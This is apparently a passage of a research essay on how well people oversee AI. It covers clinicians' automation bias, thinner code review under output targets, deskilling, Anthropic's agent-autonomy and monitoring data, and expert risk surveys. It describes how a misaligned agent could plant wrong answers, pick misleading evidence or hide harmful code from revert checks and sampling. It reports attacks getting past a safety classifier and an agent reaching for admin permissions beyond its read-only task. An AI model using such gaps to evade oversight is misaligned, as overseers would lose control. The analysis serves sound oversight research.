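Most recent experiments on whether people notice a machine's errors test doctors for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

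These figures don't carry over directly to practice, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But the effect also appears with real AI systems and doctors who know about the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who were given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. Using ChatGPT was optional, but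 about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Some studies find much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help and adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 12 of them, or 0.2%. The rate is so low partly because the AI system was wrong only 120 times. The pathologists adopted 10% of those wrong answers.

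A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should care about the 0.2%, since it measures the harm patients can expect from ordinary mistakes. For a misaligned agent, the rate per wrong answer is more relevant, because the agent might give wrong answers on purpose and choose when to give them.

An AI system might also choose which evidence it shows its supervisors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the system's answer, compared with 2 of the 25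 where they saw no such support.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so a doctor already inclined to agree may have read them more generously. Still, the result suggests that people check whether an answer looks well supported and are less careful if it does. Their own confidence is also a poor guide to when the AI is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't track whether the AI was right.

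Firms save time by delegating, and a shortage of time may make bad advice more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI help, they abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after right advice. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

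Experiments may exaggerate how readily people defer to automated systems at work, where mistakes have consequences. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, doctors' notes were similar whether or not a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying from the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment from it.

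### Twice as much code, and about as much careful review

Doctors in experiments usually have time to look at every case, but employees often don't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found this at a medium-sized software company, where the chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

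| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target, at 2.09 times the earlier rate. The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on hardly changed, from roughly eight a month per developer to nine. The rest of the growth was in pull requests that people approved without comment or didn't review at all. By this arithmetic, pull requests with no human review rose from about two a month per developer to about 14.

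Developers don't seem to have trusted AI's code more than their own. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that people were just as likely to review those labelled as AI-written. There was too much to read, because the company's total volume had grown 3.1 times and its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) likewise suggest that growing numbers of pull requests lead developers to adopt AI reviewers, not the reverse.

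This is direct evidence that an employer's target led to weaker human checks, though it comes from one company with unusually generous AI budgets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Among pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, people reviewed about 80%, a rate that held steady from early 2024. For developers who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. But the comparable rate for these developers was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so much of the gap reflects existing differences between them and other developers.

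### What flat revert rates can mean

Less review might have let more bad code through. When developers find that a change was a mistake, they often revert it, restoring the earlier code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share that developers merged stayed roughly flat.

But developers can revert only the mistakes they notice. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious defect and developers catch and revert half of those, or 2% of all changes. If the share of defective changes doubled to 8% and developers caught only a quarter of them, they would still revert 2%. A flat revert rate could therefore mean that quality held steady, or that quality fell while checking weakened.

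Code quality probably didn't collapse. Many defects show up when a program crashes or a customer complains, whether or not anybody reviewed the code. AI reviewers may also have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human comments may never have prevented many defects. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out hidden harm.

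Revert rates are nearly useless for detecting a misaligned agent. An agent that gave itself access to a customer database would have good reason to write code that ran smoothly, and people don't revert changes that seem to work. Experts could test for misalignment better by closely examining a random sample of merged changes from before and after the target, looking for unnecessary permissions as well as bugs.

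### Whether AI monitors and small teams can do the noticing

AI can also help people notice errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, again with deliberate errors in three of six ChatGPT recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Catalini and colleagues' main worry about AI checking AI was shared blind spots, which are less likely when the models come from different families. However, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the models were looking for medical errors rather than an agent's attempt to mislead them.

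Keeping a person in the loop may not improve even ordinary decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested doctors who worked with AI on diagnoses. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they got its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors and AI together didn't clearly beat AI alone. A hospital that judged its doctors only by diagnostic accuracy could reasonably question what they added. Part of their value is that they are independent of the system and can stop it if it goes wrong, which a trial of average accuracy doesn't measure.

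A few experts may provide much of this protection. In the mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Suppose the insurer's agents decide 4,000 claims a day and underpay one in 50. A handful of experts who examine 40 random claims a day have a 98% chance of seeing at least one underpaid claim within a week. If they recognise only a fifth of bad claims, their chance of noticing one that week falls to 55%. The experts should therefore decide what each claim is worth before they see the agent's figure.

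Sampling works in this example because underpayment is common. If an agent made a single fraudulent transfer hidden among ordinary payments, experts who examined 1% of payments would have a 1% chance of looking at it. A small team can therefore replace a large one for spotting patterns, but it needs automatic limits or alarms for rare and very harmful actions. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm then applies to the AI monitors too.

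### Doing the work without the machine

People can take back a delegated job only if they can still do it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on or off. In the three months before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with the tool off.

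These doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies and were still doing nearly half their examinations unaided. One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, regular unaided practice didn't prevent it.

The doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed could explain the drop in detection. Patients in the second period were younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association between the later period and lower detection remained after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining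 the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which could matter a great deal. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who noted that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and said the extra workload might be to blame.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% with the tool switched on. That is also below the rate before the tool arrived, though the difference could easily be chance. A drop would be expected if busier doctors were finding less on all days, but doctors who had grown less attentive could produce the same pattern. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination didn't change.

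*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the findings on skill loss inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost skill. The Polish result is a reasonable warning but weak proof. Even if it is taken at face value, the doctors kept about four-fifths of their detection rate. A few months of AI assistance might make experienced staff less skilled, but that is very different from not employing them.

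### Taking the work back

A delegation can be easy to reverse while the staff are still there. Zhou's hospital tried an AI colonoscopy tool for three months, found no improvement in detection and stopped using it. The tool had only assisted the doctors, so they went on working as before.

When an AI that has replaced people fails, whether they can take over depends largely on how long the work can wait. Bainbridge thought that a process that is cheap to stop should shut down when it fails. If it has to keep running but people have several minutes to think, they can take over. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build it. Even a skilled person can't step in at once. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process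 was doing.

Some staff protect their skills without being asked. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Presumably those operators ran the plant less efficiently than the control system did but were better prepared to take over when it failed.

Claims can wait longer than a chemical plant can, but not indefinitely. Suppose the insurer's 200 handlers used to settle 4,000 claims a day, and it has kept 20 of them, who can settle 400. If the agents go down for ten working days, 36,000 claims pile up. That backlog would be painful, but the agents could clear it once they were running again. The insurer could learn a lot from such an outage, or from a drill, by recording how soon people settled the first claim by hand, what share of the normal volume they reached, and how many of them had done the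 job before the agents arrived.

An outage is still easier to handle than misbehaving agents, because the insurer can't safely turn misbehaving agents back on. If replacing the other 180 handlers took a year, the backlog would reach about 900,000 claims before the new handlers could start. The insurer's managers would be under great pressure to decide that the agents were probably fine.

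## What usage data show about how much has been delegated

How close real organisations are to the insurer's position depends on how much authority they have already given to agents. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has data on how people use its Claude models and earns more when they use them more. The figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and Claude did most of the classifying because privacy rules stop Anthropic's staff from reading the conversations.

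### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer programs. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

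The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, so they may be overseeing it differently rather than less.

That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In about a third, users supplied missing technical details or corrected the agent, and in 17% they stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. The comparison is also between different people, because users who found the agent unreliable had probably given up long before a 750th session.

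Anthropic also studied firms that build Claude into their own software through its API, which connects programs to the model. A person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. The complex tasks, where people were less involved, are probably also harder to check.

Still, most people don't let Claude Code work alone for long. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks agents could already work more independently than users let them.

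People also make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users made around 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made around 80% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from users who knew the subject well, compared with five for novices. But the study omits the most heavily delegated work, the sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

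### Trust, fatigue or pressure

Experienced users may approve actions automatically more often because the agent has earned their trust, because they are tired of answering prompts, or because their employer expects more work than they can check. Some may just have taken a while to find the setting. Only pressure from employers or rivals would directly support the claim that commercial competition weakens oversight, and a rising rate of automatic approval doesn't show whether that pressure is the cause.

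The best evidence for fatigue comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

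The testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than people at work. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which would make the decline look steeper than fatigue alone would make it. But 13.6% is so low that the artificial setting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that many approve by reflex. That figure is much weaker evidence, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, so they are willing to disagree with it. They may be saving their attention for decisions that seem more important, which is sensible if the small steps are harmless.

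Evidence of commercial pressure is mostly indirect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. At business customers that have adopted auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions instead of the user, developers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. Employers would like that increase, but auto mode may not have caused it, because the more productive developers may have been the first to switch. The case of the company that told its staff to double their output is better evidence of pressure, because He and colleagues could compare reviews before and after the target was set.

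These explanations predict different behaviour, which better data could reveal:

- If people have learned to trust the agent, they should approve automatically on the kinds of task where it has served them well, and go back to checking after a serious mistake.
- If they are tired, they should spend less time on each request as the day goes on, miss dangerous ones as readily as harmless ones, and recover after a break.
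- If they are under pressure, they should check less when their employer raises a target or a deadline approaches, even if the agent's record hasn't changed.

Comparing the same person's paid work and weekend projects would also help. Mistakes usually matter less on a hobby, so if people checked less at work, pressure would be a likely reason. The most convincing test would be to plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in real work and randomly vary people's deadlines. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a similar way to keep reviewers attentive.

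Outside researchers could run some of these comparisons if developers gave them access. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The approval figures will also become harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Before then, switching off manual approval was usually the user's choice. Under the new default, a session without manual approval may mean only that the user never changed the settings.

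The change may nevertheless have made the agent safer. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers caught only six of those it missed. Adding human review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these commands were obviously dangerous. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. The commands of an agent trying to avoid detection would resemble Apollo's attacks more than the commands in the first experiment.

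### Payments and other actions that can't be undone

Anthropic's autonomy study also estimated the risk of nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's API, because a mistaken payment can be harder to reverse than an error in a draft program. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

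These figures are reassuring about typical use, but they probably overstate human oversight. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications, they found that it had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, the figures leave out any review a customer does later, where Anthropic can't see it.

The 0.8% is also a share of actions, not of agents or money. If a coding agent edits 500 files while a payment agent makes one transfer, the transfer is about 0.2% of their actions. Counting actions one at a time also doesn't show their combined effect. Reading a password, opening a customer database and sending a file might each look routine, but together they could be a theft.

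One group of actions in the sample was cryptocurrency trades that agents made on their own initiative. Claude rated the trades' average autonomy at 7.7 out of 10 and their average risk at 2.2. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, so the ratings don't show how much money agents control. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, and finance made up at most a few per cent.

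Agents may also acquire wider permissions than anyone meant to give them. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it. This looks like carelessness rather than an attempt to gain power, but without the block, Claude would have opened the account to any agent using that role, including a misaligned one.

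### Handing over whole tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, and as augmented if they use it more collaboratively, for example to learn something or improve a draft. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through the API were automated, compared with about half of conversations in its chat product. For November 2025, Anthropic put the chat figure at 45%.

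Business use then seems to have become less automated, as Anthropic (2026) reports a sharp fall in automation through the API in the March 2026 edition. Firms may have been taking work back, but the fall could also reflect a change in the traffic. Claude Code had come to account for a large share of API traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests that the index counts separately, so firms may have delegated just as much as before. Meanwhile, two kinds of automated business work at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months: finding and contacting sales prospects, and monitoring markets and proposing trades.

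The June edition rates, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks (Anthropic, 2026). About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. Writing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code. Much of the gap remained when the products used the same model.

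How much people delegate therefore seems to depend partly on the product's design, although people who want to delegate may also choose Claude Code. Developers have a commercial reason to design products that encourage delegation, since an agent that works for hours is worth more to customers than one that keeps stopping. The pressure to delegate thus comes from developers as well as from customers who want to save on wages.

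Automated use is still a poor measure of lost human control. If someone asks Claude to translate a letter and reads every line before posting it, the conversation counts as automated, but the person has kept the decision. A system that answers customers' billing questions without any staff also counts as automated, and in that case the firm has handed over authority. We can't tell from the 77% automation rate for business uses how many were of each kind.

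### More code than releases

People use agents most in software development, and even there, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI led to far more coding activity but only 30% more software releases. Before a release, a company also has to decide what the program should do, test it and agree that it is ready for customers. If people still do most of this work, agents can write far more code without gaining much more influence over what is released.

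The extra code might instead be of little value, or companies might be putting more changes into each release. Release figures also don't show who approved the changes. But they suggest that growth in AI-written code shouldn't be treated as equal growth in delegation.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Slow review gives firms a reason to automate it too, so human review may not last.

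### Claude's share of Anthropic's own research

Anthropic is also where the risks of AI takeover and gradual disempowerment overlap most. Its agents help build future AI systems, so a misaligned agent could have unusually valuable access, and the company's researchers could gradually lose their understanding of how those systems work. In September 2026, the company introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index to measure how much of this work Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* lists the levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

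Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

This is fast growth, but the scale may make it look more sudden than it was. If a researcher who used to give Claude five detailed instructions for an experiment now gives it one general instruction, the task moves from AL3 to AL4, even if the researcher checks the result just as carefully as before. A modest improvement could have moved a large share of tasks across that boundary if many were already close to it in February.

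Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on Slack messages and other work records. Errors could bias the index in either direction. If Claude identified human involvement that wasn't there, as it sometimes did in the autonomy study, the index would understate how much Claude leads. But the index would overstate this if the records left out conversations in which researchers made the important decisions.

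METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February, and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Work records avoid some of the problems of asking staff for their impressions. But METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it, so the absence of AL5 work is only limited reassurance.

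Outsiders may soon be able to check the index. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

The index is good evidence that Anthropic has delegated a lot of important work to Claude in a short time. It is weaker evidence that the same incentive drives both AI takeover and gradual disempowerment. It doesn't show whether Claude's permissions grew along with its share of the work, or whether researchers lost skills or bargaining power. Anthropic may also be delegating to keep up with other AI developers rather than to save on wages.

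The monitoring figures are more informative about oversight. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion that month. A second system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that review passed around 50 of them to people.

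People see more than those 50 transcripts, since researchers also supervise the agents they use. But the central check depends almost entirely on other AI systems to choose the right transcripts. If these monitors choose well, 50 may be enough. Anthropic could test this by having people read a random sample of the transcripts the monitors did not flag.

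## What experts, firms and workers say in surveys

Usage data show how much people have delegated, but not why they did it or what they think will happen as a result. Surveys can cover both, but they record opinions rather than outcomes.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading the others' answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

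Two of the 24 risks are close to the ones discussed here. Loss of human agency, which is close to gradual disempowerment, occurs when people delegate key decisions to AI or AI makes decisions that reduce human control. This might leave people disempowered or less able to think for themselves. Misalignment, which is close to AI takeover, occurs when AI acts against human goals or values, perhaps by deceiving people or seeking power. Experts rated only the risks they knew about; 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency and 125 in misalignment.

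Both categories also include much smaller harms. One expert's examples of lost agency included people who use a chatbot as a daily therapist, and another expert counted a coding agent as misaligned for deleting part of a company's database.

### How the experts rated the two risks

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, an expert who gave 10 points to minor harm, 50 to substantial, 30 to severe and 10 to catastrophic put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the average severity at 3.4. Experts did this twice for the five years to 2030, first assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

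| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

With pragmatic measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency at between 5% and 10%, roughly the same as from misalignment. Without new measures, neither was among the five most severe risks, which had average severity ratings of 3.44 to 3.49. Pragmatic measures lowered the average rating of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

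Misalignment's fall of eight percentage points was one of the largest. This may be because experts think misalignment is relatively easy to reduce, or because a risk that starts higher has further to fall. Saeri and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They also kept their description of the measures deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined better security at AI companies and another a powerful new regulator.

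Competitive dynamics is the category closest to commercial pressure, but it covers AI developers and states that race each other, not firms such as an insurer that buys AI agents because its rivals have. The category's chance of catastrophe fell by more than half, which seems encouraging because it suggests that affordable measures could ease this kind of pressure.

Power centralisation fell by less, and inequality and unemployment also stayed at 11% with pragmatic measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough when the problem comes from competition or the replacement of human labour. This fits the view that making agents reliable would do more to prevent takeover than disempowerment, but the ratings support that view only weakly because they differ by just a few points and come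 from different groups of experts. For power centralisation alone, the 95% confidence interval without new measures ran from 12% to 25%.

### Whether the two ratings go together

Saeri and colleagues don't report whether experts' ratings of loss of agency and misalignment are correlated. They think catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, but they didn't ask experts how likely several were to happen together. The average expert claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, so many probably rated both loss of agency and misalignment. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the correlation between the two ratings.

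It would be hard to interpret, though, because someone who is gloomy about AI in general would rate both risks highly even if the two were unrelated. Conditional questions would be more useful. Experts could estimate the chance of a takeover, then estimate it again supposing that most large firms no longer employed anyone who could do the work without AI. A higher second estimate would mean they believed that disempowerment raises takeover risk. To find out whether they believed the two risks had a common cause, researchers could ask how much each would fall if firms no longer feared losing customers to rivals that automated first.

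### Comments that connect the risks

Saeri and colleagues published three to five written comments on each risk. They chose these comments partly because several experts had made similar points. The comments show which connections experts make, but not how many experts make them.

One expert wrote that competitive dynamics are "upstream to many of the risks" in five of the study's seven groups. These include loss of agency and misalignment, so the comment is close to the common-cause reading. Another expert traced severe harms to cutting corners on safety and pressure to deploy, and had changed their scores after reading other experts' comments. The Delphi method encourages such changes, so the experts' agreement in the last round isn't independent.

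A third expert named both loss of agency and misalignment as top concerns, for different reasons. The expert expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too much to switch them off. This could disempower people even if none of the agents sought power. The expert's concern about misalignment rested on the well-known arguments of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on superintelligent AI.

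Other experts described disempowerment without misaligned AI. One imagined people delegating so much to tools owned by two companies that people's critical thinking declined and the companies gained influence. That would be power concentration, which Davidson also expects in a world of aligned AI. Another expert expected companies to replace human work with systems they didn't understand, and blamed the way people use AI rather than misalignment. These comments count against the view that AI takeover and gradual disempowerment are the same process, at least as evidence of what experts believe.

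One expert, who mentioned gradual disempowerment by name, put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without new measures and 5% with them, reasoning that cheap controls seldom address it. Saeri and colleagues also use Kulveit and colleagues' argument to explain why some risks would persist despite pragmatic measures. If experts learned the argument from the same few papers, their agreement with it adds little independent support.

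### What counts as a catastrophe

The 9% chance of catastrophe from misalignment includes outcomes other than AI takeover. Saeri and colleagues counted any harm above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, along with less measurable outcomes such as the global collapse of democracy. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year losing a year of work would reach the $100 billion threshold, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

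Earlier forecasting tournaments used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The choice of experts could also explain part of this difference. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people invited through trackable channels took part. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to accept.

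The five-year limit makes it especially hard to compare a slow danger with a sudden one. Someone who expects people to lose most of their economic influence by 2045 could reasonably predict little harm from this by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that their scale made security disasters easier to picture than gradual economic change. The similar ratings for misalignment and loss of agency are therefore weak evidence of which is the greater long-term danger.

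### What large companies tell the public

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same 24 risks in annual reports, policies and other public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. An AI model classified passages from the documents, and human reviewers checked its classifications.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 didn't acknowledge any risk from AI. Forty-one acknowledged discrimination, more than any other risk. Four acknowledged loss of human agency, three inequality and unemployment, and two misalignment. None acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralisation.

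All the companies that acknowledged loss of agency or misalignment were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 21 finance and insurance companies among the largest 100 acknowledged either. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered more severe.

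Silence is weak evidence that a company is ignoring a risk, since it may manage the risk without saying so. Saeri and colleagues emailed companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email responded. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because it includes only publicly traded companies.

Companies may still feel pressure from rivals despite the complete absence of competitive dynamics, because that category is about a race that makes AI less safe. A company that warns investors it could lose business to a rival with better AI is describing a danger to itself. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that US companies mainly discussed legal and competitive concerns when they disclosed AI risks in their annual filings. This is some evidence that firms worry about falling behind, although companies also include standard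 warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Companies more likely leave out harm to other people because they have little reason to report it. An insurer might warn its shareholders that criminals could use AI to invent claims, because the insurer would pay for the fraud, but it would gain nothing by announcing that its claims handlers had lost their bargaining power.

Companies are more willing to describe what they are doing about AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported at least one measure, but they rarely said which risk it was meant to address. An insurer's report that people oversee its AI could mean that a claims handler decides every claim or that a manager glances at the monthly totals.

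### Reasons for adopting AI

According to US Census Bureau figures that Saeri and colleagues cite, the share of US companies with at least 250 employees that say they use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August, compared with 22% of all US businesses. These figures measure use rather than delegation, so an insurer whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters counts the same as one whose AI agents pay claims without approval.

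Large firms may use more AI because they can afford it, or because they have more people who might introduce it. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of introducing AI, about 5% of firms with five employees would use it, compared with 92% of firms with 250. The difference in AI use between large and small firms therefore doesn't show which of them face more competition.

The most direct evidence about motives in either study comes from observers rather than managers. One of the Delphi experts wrote that small firms face competitive pressure from early adopters of AI, and expected lower profit margins to push these firms towards offering worse jobs. Another compared AI developers with car and chemical companies, and expected the developers to release models they knew would probably cause harm. Both comments support the idea that firms' fear of rivals matters, but neither expert was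 describing their own decision to delegate.

Asking managers why they delegate to AI would help, but they might give whichever reason sounded best. A survey could avoid some of this problem by offering every manager the same hypothetical agent at the same price and telling a random half that their main competitor already used it. If that half would give the agent more authority or check its work less than the other half would, fear of rivals would be a likely reason; if not, savings alone might explain most of the delegation. Because the purchase would be hypothetical, researchers would still need to compare the answers with what similar firms did.

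### What workers want to hand over

The Delphi experts considered workers among the people most exposed to the risks. Saeri and colleagues grouped employees subject to AI decisions with consumers and the general public, and the experts rated this group highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks but gave it only minimal or moderate responsibility for addressing most of them. One expert explained that people in this group have little power to address the risks. Another thought clerical and back-office workers were especially vulnerable because they have little bargaining power and AI can quickly take over their tasks.

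Workers' preferences matter for the claim that commercial pressure drives delegation, because workers may start some of it themselves. Insurance claims handlers might be glad to let an agent type up accident reports, even at an insurer with no competitors. They might be less willing to let it decide claims, since that part of the job makes them hard to replace. Researchers would therefore have to ask workers about particular tasks, and distinguish wanting help with a task from wanting to give up the decision.

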